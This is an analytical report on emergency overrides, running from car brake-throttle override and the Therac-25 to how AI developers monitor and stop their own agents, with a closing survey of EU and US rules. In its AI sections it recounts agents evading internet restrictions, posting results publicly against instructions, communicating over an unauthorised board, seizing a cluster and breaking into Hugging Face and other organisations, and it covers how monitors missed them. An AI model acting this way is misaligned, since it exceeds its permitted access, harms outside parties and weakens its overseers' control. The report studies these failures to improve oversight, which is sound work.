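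Brake-throttle override works through the engine's electronics, so carmakers could add it fairly cheaply to models with an electronic throttle. Models with a mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine needed a different throttle system first. NHTSA's proposal would have applied only to new vehicles, not to cars already on the road.

Nearly all new light vehicles sold in the US had the feature by model year 2012, and all had it by model year 2018, before NHTSA had decided whether to require it. NHTSA dropped the proposal in May 2019. In the withdrawal notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019), the agency said that a requirement was no longer necessary and that it did not expect any carmaker to remove the feature. It also cited difficulties in designing objective tests.

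Safety advocates objected that carmakers might have fitted the feature because they expected a rule. Without one, carmakers could leave it out of future models or sell it as a luxury option, according to Automotive Fleet. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the withdrawal also meant NHTSA would set no braking distance for cars with the feature. In 2012, NHTSA had expected existing systems to meet its proposed standard without significant modification, so the lack of a required distance matters more for future designs than for cars already sold.

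NHTSA believed the feature would prevent most crashes caused by stuck accelerators, but had no statistical estimate of how many lives it would save. A direct test of whether timing matters would compare these crashes in cars that had the feature from the factory, got it later or never had it, though there may be too few crashes for a clear answer. In principle, a correctly installed software update should work as well as the factory version, because both make the same engine computer give the brake priority over the accelerator. The main drawback of adding the feature later is that people drive the car without it until the update.

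The feature is a good model for a retrofit because it works even if nobody has diagnosed the cause of the problem. It reduces power whether a floor mat, a worn pedal or an electronic fault is holding the throttle open, provided the engine's computer still responds to the brake signal. Drivers also trigger it by braking, which they already do in an emergency. But it can't help a driver who presses the accelerator thinking it is the brake.

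### The Therac-25

A closer comparison is between the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, and an earlier model. It is only indirectly relevant to human overrides because it concerns automatic interlocks, which block a dangerous action without waiting for a person.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one it used for electron treatment. A turntable moved a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. If the strong beam fired when the target and filter were out of position, the patient received a massive overdose.

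The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against overdoses. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from the effects.

Two of those deaths followed treatments in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. In each case the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e" for electron, and finished editing within about eight seconds. The software did not register the change while setting the machine's magnets, so it kept the beam settings for X-rays while the turntable moved to the electron position. The patient in March received the overdose in less than a second, too fast for anyone to stop it. The machine then paused and displayed a dose that was too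 low, so the operator pressed a key to continue and the beam fired again. Four months earlier, Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment instead of pausing it. AECL had only reduced the number of times an operator could continue, from five to three.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week while new students were learning to use it, and then sometimes not again for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, which triggered the error. Each time, the hardware kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

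So the same software error killed two people on a machine without the protective hardware and injured nobody on a machine that had it. The models differed in other ways, but this is good evidence for protection that does not depend on the software it guards against. It is weaker evidence that the protection must be there from the start, because AECL later added similar hardware to the Therac-25.

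AECL's earlier retrofit probably missed the real fault, and it made the next accident harder to recognise. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned the switch system, and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the modification in September and overdosed a patient in December. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose, partly because of AECL's claim.

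A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable in September 1985. AECL announced one in February 1987, and four of the six overdoses happened in between. The sensor would probably not have prevented the two overdoses in Tyler, because the turntable was in the position the operator had selected and the beam was wrong.

After the Tyler accidents, AECL planned a more general protection, a separate circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. Before AECL installed it, a second patient in Yakima received an overdose in January 1987 because of a different software error. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this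 overdose as well.

The final plan came in July 1987, more than two years after the first overdose. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had overseen the changes, could not promise that AECL had found every software error, but he was confident that the new protections would prevent catastrophic results. By then the Therac-25 had independent protection of the kind its predecessor had.

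### What retrofits get wrong

The most obvious problem with a retrofit is delay. The delay can continue after a fix exists, as with China Airlines 140, which crashed ten months after Airbus offered the modification. A retrofit may also reach only part of a fleet, as with brake-throttle override, because older equipment can lack the parts it needs.

Retrofits may also be too specific to the last accident. AECL's new switches dealt with the cause it suspected in Hamilton, just as Knight Capital's safeguards after its 2011 losses dealt only with test data. A control that responds to the harmful result, such as too strong a beam or an engine pulling against the brakes, covers causes that nobody has identified yet.

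Changing a system can also introduce new faults, as in seven of HSE's incidents. The FDA worried about this and told AECL to test its software rigorously after every modification. Testing a retrofit on its own is not enough, because the new part may work perfectly and still disturb something else.

### What incidents teach designers

Designers have to guess how a system will fail and how people will respond, but an incident can show them. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS were also wrong.

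Somebody has to establish those facts first. In Tyler, the hospital physicist Fritz Hager worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they could reproduce the error. They found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. AECL's own engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained this. In Hamilton, AECL acted without reproducing the fault, so its retrofit was as much a guess as the original design, and arguably more dangerous because hospitals assumed that AECL had learned from the accident.

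People who use a machine every day may also see weaknesses that its designers miss. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock to its Therac-25. AECL, the manufacturer, called it redundant, but other users disagreed. In March 1987, users, regulators and AECL met and agreed on a list of modifications in one day. Those users would have helped just as much before the first overdose, so this is also a reason to consult them during design.

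Protection that is designed in can still be removed in a later redesign. The Therac-25 lost interlocks that the Therac-20 had, probably because their success made them look unnecessary. Engineers sometimes have a better reason to remove a control. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that only an automated system can drive (Cannon, 2026, *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*). Vehicles that people can also drive would have to keep them. A brake pedal is of little use without a driver, but if carmakers remove it, passengers lose a familiar way to stop the car and may need another.

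### Successful overrides seldom produce a report

When fuses blew on the Chicago Therac-20, the designed-in protection had worked and no patient was injured, so nobody wrote an accident report. Borger connected the blown fuses to a dangerous software error only after the accidents in Tyler. Collections of accidents leave out most events like this, which makes designed-in protection look worse than it is.

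Suppose that in one year designed-in overrides stop 990 of 1,000 faults, and retrofitted overrides stop 40 of 50. Each group has ten accidents. A researcher who reads only the accident reports would think the two kinds equally unreliable, although the designed-in overrides failed 1% of the time and the retrofits 20%. If retrofits faced more faults than designed-in overrides, relying on accident reports alone could make the retrofits look worse than they are.

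Many harmful events are missing as well. According to 1989 testimony cited by Leveson and Turner, the US General Accounting Office found that the FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals. At the time of the Therac-25 accidents, manufacturers were required to report such events, but hospitals were not.

Even complete records would not make the comparison fair, because owners usually add overrides to systems that have already failed, and those systems may have been more dangerous than average to begin with. A retrofit could halve a machine's accident rate and still leave it more dangerous than one that never needed a retrofit. Companies could produce better evidence by recording every time an override operates, including when no accident follows, and comparing the same system before and after a change.

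The cases below are the well-documented ones, so the number of successes in each group is not a measure of how often that kind of override works. The delay for a retrofit runs from the first known warning or incident, and the delay for an improvised override runs from the start of the fault.

| Case | Moment of adding | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-20 interlocks | Designed in | None | Kept the beam off despite a software error |
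| CME's five-second pause, 2010 | Designed in | None | Prices began to recover afterwards |
| 737 MAX cutout switches | Designed in | None | Helped save Lion Air 043, but left Ethiopian 302 without electric trim |
| Chernobyl shutdown button | Designed in | None | Briefly raised the reactor's power |
| Cloudflare's kill switch, December 2025 | Designed in | None | Caused an outage of about 25 minutes |
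| Knight Capital's attempted repair, 2012 | Improvised | Less than 45 minutes | Spread the fault to seven more servers |
| OpenAI's recovery, December 2024 | Improvised | 1 hour 45 minutes to the first recovery | Restored all clusters in under five hours |
| A300 autopilot disconnect in go-around mode | Retrofitted | About 8 years until Airbus offered it | Not yet fitted to China Airlines 140 |
| Therac-25 hardware protections | Retrofitted | About 2 years | All six known overdoses came earlier |
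| Brake-throttle override after the 2009 Lexus crash | Retrofitted | About 3 years to reach nearly all new US models | NHTSA had no estimate of lives saved |
| MCAS redesign | Retrofitted | About 2 years | One faulty vane can no longer trigger it repeatedly |
| China's circuit breaker, 2016 | Retrofitted | Months after the falls of 2015 | Suspended after four trading days |

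## How do AI developers stop their own agents?

AI agents can do harm before any customer uses them, because developers let them run programs and use other tools during training and testing. OpenAI is the best-documented case. During 2026 it paused its agents several times and added new ways of stopping them, most of them after an incident. Most of the evidence about these overrides comes from OpenAI's own posts, in which the company is unusually frank about what failed.

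A research experiment is easier to stop than an aircraft or an online service. Nobody outside the laboratory depends on it, so switching it off is usually safe, and the main loss is time and computing power. The hard part is noticing what an agent is doing and getting people to agree that it has to stop.

### From single actions to whole sessions

Many controls on AI assistants deal with one action at a time. They block a forbidden action and ask the user to approve a sensitive one, as OpenAI explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Suppose an agent asks to open a staff list, then to copy the email addresses into a new file, and then to attach that file to a message for a supplier. A user who sees these requests an hour apart, among dozens of others, might approve all three, even though she would never have agreed to give the supplier everyone's email address.

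OpenAI built a research model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent about an hour getting past a restriction on outside access, then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

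OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other competitors on the benchmark had already read it, and six later record entries cited it. The leak did little harm because it revealed only a good idea for training small models. Still, an hour is plenty of time, and a monitor that followed the whole attempt could have stopped the model before it posted anything.

Because of incidents like this, OpenAI suspended its staff's access to the model while it built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. This resembles the short, reversible intervention that Herrmann proposes, except that a machine starts the pause and a person ends it. Because the session waits for a person, a timer can't restart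 it too soon. But the user who decides also wants the task finished, so she has a reason to click "continue".

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low severity. It gives no numbers, and the model did not always misbehave the same way the second time.

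The severity ratings also seem too lenient. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it could run. Rating such a case by its outcome understates its severity, because the harm was avoided only by chance.

When OpenAI described this on 20 July 2026, staff had had limited access again for several weeks, and it had seen no serious circumvention in that time. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and was adjusting it to interrupt less often, which should reduce alarm fatigue.

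### The Hugging Face break-in

On the day OpenAI published that post, its investigators connected its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards and had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Almost 700 of them took part, according to *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA*, an article on the French technology site Clubic.

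The new session monitor could not have helped, because it watched a different model in a different setting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline from which readers can reconstruct what staff could see.

| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | One internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed |
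| 4–8 July | An outage of an internal service, caused by the agents | Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of an intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own agents |
| 19 July | A security alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the test runs and investigating |
| 20–21 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

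The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI took eight days to notice anything and another day to understand what had happened, although the first warning had come about six weeks before the break-in. Even a kill switch that worked in a millisecond would not have shortened either delay.

The repair in early July resembles AECL's first modification of the Therac-25. Security staff treated the outage as a weakness in one service and repaired that service. Rebuilding it happened to erase the agents' messages, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Nobody had yet recognised the agents' behaviour as the problem, so staff restarted the tests.

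OpenAI is not quite consistent about whether it should have responded sooner to the early warnings. In its blog post, it says that with hindsight some of them should have triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report it says only that they could have.

Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, including staff's use of its most capable models and many of its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks and is scored on the results. The monitors did not run on the tests that led to the break-in. As a result, the researchers conducting the tests got no alert, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

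OpenAI reduced some safeguards to find out what the models could do at their most capable. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure during such a test, but they might also hide an ability that the test is meant to reveal. That risk doesn't justify leaving out monitoring, which can be done without changing what the model is able to do.

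OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the incident is a favourable test because OpenAI used its findings from the investigation to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident the monitor's developers had never seen.

### Pausing the research

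OpenAI's immediate response was an improvised override. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its most capable models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The pause was broad because staff could not yet tell which experiments were safe. They soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

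OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also had a new model, Astra, to consider. In early August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability, at which its own policy required a pause in development.

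That policy gave OpenAI a reason to stop that did not depend on anyone's judgement during a crisis. Such a trigger works only if people recognise when it applies. OpenAI acted while the evidence about Astra was still preliminary, and waiting for certainty would have made the commitment much weaker.

A pause is useful mainly for what people do during it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) casts doubt on whether a temporary pause is enough. It quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, as saying that researchers inside the laboratories had found the problem more widespread than they first thought. This is weak evidence because Shipper was reporting other people's concerns, but OpenAI's next serious failure came about a month after it announced the two-week pause.

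### The 30-minute rule

During August, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system with a deadline for people to act:

1. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity continuously as it produces output.
2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after it first picks up the suspicious activity.
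4. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

At the last step, OpenAI's rule requires an operator to stop the run unless she can convince herself that nothing is wrong, whereas operators facing an ordinary alarm often wait until they are convinced there is a problem. The rule also protects her from blame for a needless pause.

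The two 30-minute periods add up to an hour, plus any time before the detectors pick up the activity. An hour would have been short enough for the Hugging Face attack, which developed over days, but barely short enough for the model that posted its results publicly, which took about an hour to get past the restriction. An agent that could do serious damage in ten minutes would finish long before the deadline.

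OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model output it monitors, though the figure varies widely. An experiment that used 1,000 processor-hours to produce output would need about 200 more for monitoring. The rule also takes staff time and causes needless pauses, both of which depend on how many alerts are false.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose. This closes the gap from July, when the monitors covered some experiments but not the tests that went wrong.

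The rule still depends on someone acting. If the people on duty disagree, or each assumes that another team is handling the alert, the run continues past the deadline. A fail-closed version would pause the run automatically after 30 minutes unless someone had confirmed that the alert was false. OpenAI said in August that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases and clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

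### The failed stop of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. *Durum ciddi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, gives the times from OpenAI's incident report.

| Stage | Clock time | Minutes | Share of the total |
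|---|---|---|---|
| From the first outside answer to the alert | 09:50–10:02 | 12 | 7% |
| From the alert to a person's acknowledgement | 10:02–10:05 | 3 | 2% |
| From the acknowledgement to the manual stop | 10:05–12:34 | 149 | 91% |

Deciding and acting took far longer than detection. If the monitor had raised its alert immediately and the later steps had taken just as long, the run would still have continued for 152 minutes. If the run had been stopped as soon as someone acknowledged the alert, it would have ended after 15 minutes.

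OpenAI's response time could fairly be measured from before 09:50, because the agent had already tried and failed several times to reach the internet. Those attempts gave OpenAI a chance to act before one succeeded. But according to OpenAI's statement in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, its case for the run's safety assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded. A monitor that waits for a successful attempt misses the useful warning that a failed one gives with almost no harm done.

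The delay is worse given the 30-minute rule OpenAI had announced a month earlier. The alert had the highest priority. Counting from 10:02, staff had until 10:32 to establish that it was false or pause the run. They stopped the run two hours after that deadline.

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the missing automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The most likely explanation is that staff trusted the automation. People who expect a system to stop every dangerous run may assume that a run it doesn't stop is safe. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita would call this an error of omission. In that case the automatic stop did more harm than having none, because without it the people on duty would have known that the decision was theirs.

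The damage seems to have been small. The agent sent the chatbot a test question and then 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from its task, and finally reported that it could not find the answer. But OpenAI did not know that at 10:05, and an agent attacking a hospital would have had the same two and a half hours.

OpenAI's later review found similar earlier attempts that its monitoring had partly misjudged. In some cases the agent had received only a standard reply saying that the outside service had closed, and the monitor treated this as proof that the agent had no internet access. Another detector, for unusual network activity, did not cover this training environment.

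OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap, confirmed the fix and tested its systems further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment instead, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It added two separate barriers, either of which would have kept this agent off the internet.

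It also began testing the whole process from alert to response, which may be the most valuable change. A drill in August with a fake alert might have shown that the run kept going and that staff didn't know what to do.

### How Control Room works

OpenAI later introduced a kill switch for its research, called Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* and Clubic explain how it works:

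1. A researcher registers a new experiment, or job, and receives a unique job identifier. If the job involves agents, it also needs an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe to run.
2. Whenever the job asks a model for output, it sends its identifier with the request.
3. The request goes to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on OpenAI's processors. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
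4. To stop the job, an engineer or an automatic monitor tells Control Room to withdraw that permission.
5. The engines then refuse every further request from the job, whichever model or server it tries. Other jobs continue normally.

OpenAI puts the check for a stop order in the inference engine rather than in each experiment's code. Researchers write their own programs and change them constantly, so a stop function in each program would need hundreds of implementations, any of which a single bug could disable. OpenAI uses only a few kinds of inference engine, and an agent can't take another step without one. A check there works even if the experiment's program is faulty or ignores the order.

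It also makes the stop harder for the agent to interfere with. In July, the agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, so nobody could have relied on a stop command that ran on that cluster. The Therac-20's interlocks were similarly separate from the software that controlled the machine.

OpenAI says that a job loses all further output within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the order. The engines handle too many requests to check each one afresh, so they reuse a stored copy of an earlier answer for a short time, and a job can continue until that copy expires. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay.

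Thirty-five seconds is a short time for a person, but in that time an agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions, and a job running 700 such agents could take 4,900.

Control Room is fail-closed. If it breaks down or someone switches it off or sabotages it, the engines reject all requests to the research models until it works again. This design suits research better than it would suit ChatGPT, and OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw a model from the public.

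A fail-closed design stops work when its check fails, which can still tempt people to get around it. If Control Room fails for three hours the night before a deadline, a researcher who knows how to start an inference engine without the check has a strong reason to do so. OpenAI therefore runs agents and scripts that continuously search its infrastructure for engines operating without Control Room. A plant's control room displays its bypasses for a similar purpose, but technicians declare those bypasses, while OpenAI has to find engines that somebody may have started by mistake or hidden on purpose.

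### What a 35-second stop leaves out

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives an order, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. The table applies the maximum delay, rounded up to a minute, to the September incident.

| When Control Room receives the order | End of the agent's output | Minutes since the first outside answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, from the monitor | 10:03 | 13 |
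| 10:05, from the person who acknowledged the alert | 10:06 | 16 |
| 10:32, when the 30-minute deadline expires | 10:33 | 43 |
| 12:34, when staff actually stopped the run | 12:35 | 165 |

Control Room would have saved no time if staff had been just as unsure. Its main advantage is in the first row. Clubic reports that OpenAI lets the monitoring model stop an experiment on its own in serious enough cases, and Control Room gives that model a reliable way to do it. The decision that took most of the time in September then happens earlier, when people choose which cases are serious enough.

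A monitor that is allowed to stop experiments will sometimes stop good ones, and researchers who lose a day's work to a mistake will ask for a higher threshold. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not disclosed how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can judge whether the threshold is sensible.

A stop also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Control Room cannot recall a message or restore a deleted file. The experiment's program may also keep running after it loses access to the model. Suppose an agent has written a script that uploads 10,000 files over an hour, and someone stops the job five minutes into the upload. The agent can't write another script, but the first one will upload the remaining 9,000 or so files unless somebody also ends the program or cuts its network connection.

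Control Room also does not govern models that other companies run. The September agent was consulting an outside chatbot, and a program left running could in principle keep doing so. Responders therefore need at least two more overrides, one for the program and one for the network, and need to know what order to use them in.

No independent organisation has published a test of Control Room. The 35-second maximum is OpenAI's own figure, and it may not hold under heavy load or during an attack. A convincing test would measure the time from an agent's first forbidden action to the last effect of that action, with staff who didn't know a test was under way.

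### Anthropic and Meta

Other developers have had similar incidents but have revealed less about how they stop their agents. TechSpot notes that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and broke into three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents dated back to April, although Anthropic disclosed them only at the end of July. If Anthropic learned of them shortly before disclosing them, its main delay was in detection, as OpenAI's was in July.

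Anthropic also responded with a pause. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) likewise describes the training pause as temporary and partial. Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's first one, which covered every research run that could execute code or use internet tools. A narrower pause interrupts less work, but it requires the developer to know which activities are risky, and OpenAI had been wrong about that before July.

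In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system during a test. Meta said the independent company running the test had configured it wrongly, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026). That error may explain how the model reached the internet, but not why nobody stopped it in time.

An agent is harder to stop when outsiders test it, because the tester may be the only one who can see what the agent is doing, while the developer controls the model. Unless the tester can order a stop directly, it has to reach someone at the developer who believes the warning and has the authority to act on it. A system like Control Room could help if the model still ran on the developer's own engines, because the developer could let the tester withdraw permission for that one job.

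Axios reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts alone don't show which company's models are safer, because a fair comparison would depend on how many tests each model took and under what conditions.

### Learning from limited use

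OpenAI argues from its experience with the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can reveal everything a model will do, because test conditions never exactly match real use. It therefore recommends "iterative deployment", in which a developer releases a model in stages, starting with a few users under close monitoring, and keeps the ability to pause or withdraw it. The developer can then use each failure to improve its tests and safeguards before giving more people access.

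Some evidence supports the argument. Earlier tests had missed the model's persistence, which OpenAI's staff discovered while few people had access to it. Designers in other fields have also missed faults that became obvious in use, as Boeing did with MCAS.

But iterative deployment relies on early mistakes staying small. The model's public post came from such an early stage, and the Hugging Face attack came from a test of the models' capabilities. If an agent can attack other companies during a test, the test is already a kind of deployment, and the developer needs working overrides before it begins.

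In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for taking the long-running model offline and explaining why. He accepts monitoring as an extra layer of defence, but not as a lasting answer to models that keep trying to evade their restrictions, because those models will get better at avoiding the monitors. He thinks iterative development can work if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but is dangerous if they use it to patch one symptom after another.

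Before the July incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the attack came from that group. To address this underlying problem, OpenAI is now also training models to recognise an impossible task and either stop or ask for clarification. If a model stops at the right moment, a human would not need to override it.

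The September incident shows the limits of that approach. OpenAI said the training already correctly penalised what the agent did. This was one agent partway through its training, so it doesn't prove that such training fails, but it suggests that developers will need dependable overrides as long as they can't be sure the training has worked.

OpenAI's repairs point to another objection, that the agents had access they did not need. The test environment in July included a shared service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI has since removed vulnerable shared services and reduced the permissions that stay on between tasks. After September, it limited the training environment's network requests to a short list. A developer can make such changes without predicting how an agent will misbehave, by working out which connections the task requires and closing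 the others.

Some of the access had a purpose, since many tasks require an agent to install software. OpenAI had also tested the July environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The difficulty of foreseeing such flaws is a good argument for monitors and kill switches, but it does little to excuse how OpenAI handled the six weeks between the first warning and the break-in, when an internal team had already seen agents doing what the tests had failed to predict.

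## What do AI laws and official guidance require?

OpenAI built Control Room by choice. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that, according to Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, US companies have no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their own AI systems. The European Union has written such a duty into law, but it does not apply yet. In the US, government agencies have published voluntary practices, and members of Congress have proposed bills.

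| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US agencies' ten practices | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind? | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Only if it becomes law |
| Whom does it cover? | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | The largest commercial developers |
| Must the override exist beforehand? | Yes | Recommended | Yes, and the government could also order a stop after an incident |
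| Must anyone test it? | Yes, before sale or first use | Recommended before use and before a restart | Officials could check compliance after an order |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state". The Act requires these abilities only as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs a literal stop button.

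The power to reverse an AI system's decisions can matter as much as the power to stop the system. Suppose an employer's AI system has wrongly rejected 300 job applicants since Monday. Stopping it on Friday protects later applicants, but the 300 stay rejected until someone reverses those decisions.

The Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, along with lending and education. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts, from August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

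The supplier has to test the system against the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into use. The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act doesn't require that organisation to hold drills, so a recruiter may never have practised stopping the system before she needs to.

Article 14 would not have applied to OpenAI's incidents in 2026. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, and a general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself. Other provisions let the European Commission ask the developer of such a model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that doesn't comply. But these provisions concern what the developer supplies to others, and OpenAI's agents were running in its own research clusters.

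### The US agencies' ten practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The agencies were NIST, which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Their recommendations are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI, because a recent executive order tells US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

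The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable risk of it. By that definition, the OpenAI agent's failed attempts to reach the internet on 20 September were probably near-misses.

Before an agent starts work, operators should decide how they will respond to particular situations and build controls that enforce those decisions automatically. They should also be able to block, contain or end an agent's activity quickly. The agencies recommend testing these controls before use and holding drills.

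Under the later practices, which cover the response itself, operators should automatically shut down the affected activity and pause similar agents, according to a lawyer's summary in the National Law Review. Pausing similar agents is sensible because they often have the same model and permissions, and therefore the same weakness.

The Vanguard USA reports that operators should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor breaks down or someone tampers with it. If a monitor is down for an hour, an agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 unmonitored actions. A fail-closed policy would pause the agent as soon as the monitor stopped. If the monitor often restarts, that would interrupt a lot of harmless work, so an operator might give it a minute to recover, during which the agent would take 12 unmonitored actions.

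Before restarting agents, operators should check that the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the record of what the agent did. OpenAI would have failed these checks in early July, when it resumed its cybersecurity tests without monitors.

Replaying a record of an incident is easier than making the agent misbehave again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop noted that an AI system may respond differently each time, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. A replay avoids this problem because the recorded actions don't change, but it can't show whether the monitor would catch a new kind of incident.

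If an incident happens during a model's training, the agencies add a condition for restarting, which is that the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make similar behaviour harder to detect. For instance, a model penalised only when a monitor detects its misbehaviour might learn to avoid detection.

This guidance is voluntary, but a lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If a supplier sued because an agent had damaged its systems, the supplier's lawyers could ask when the developer had last tested the agent's shutdown. That seems likely, but a court would still have to decide how much weight to give voluntary guidance.

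### Organisations that agents reach

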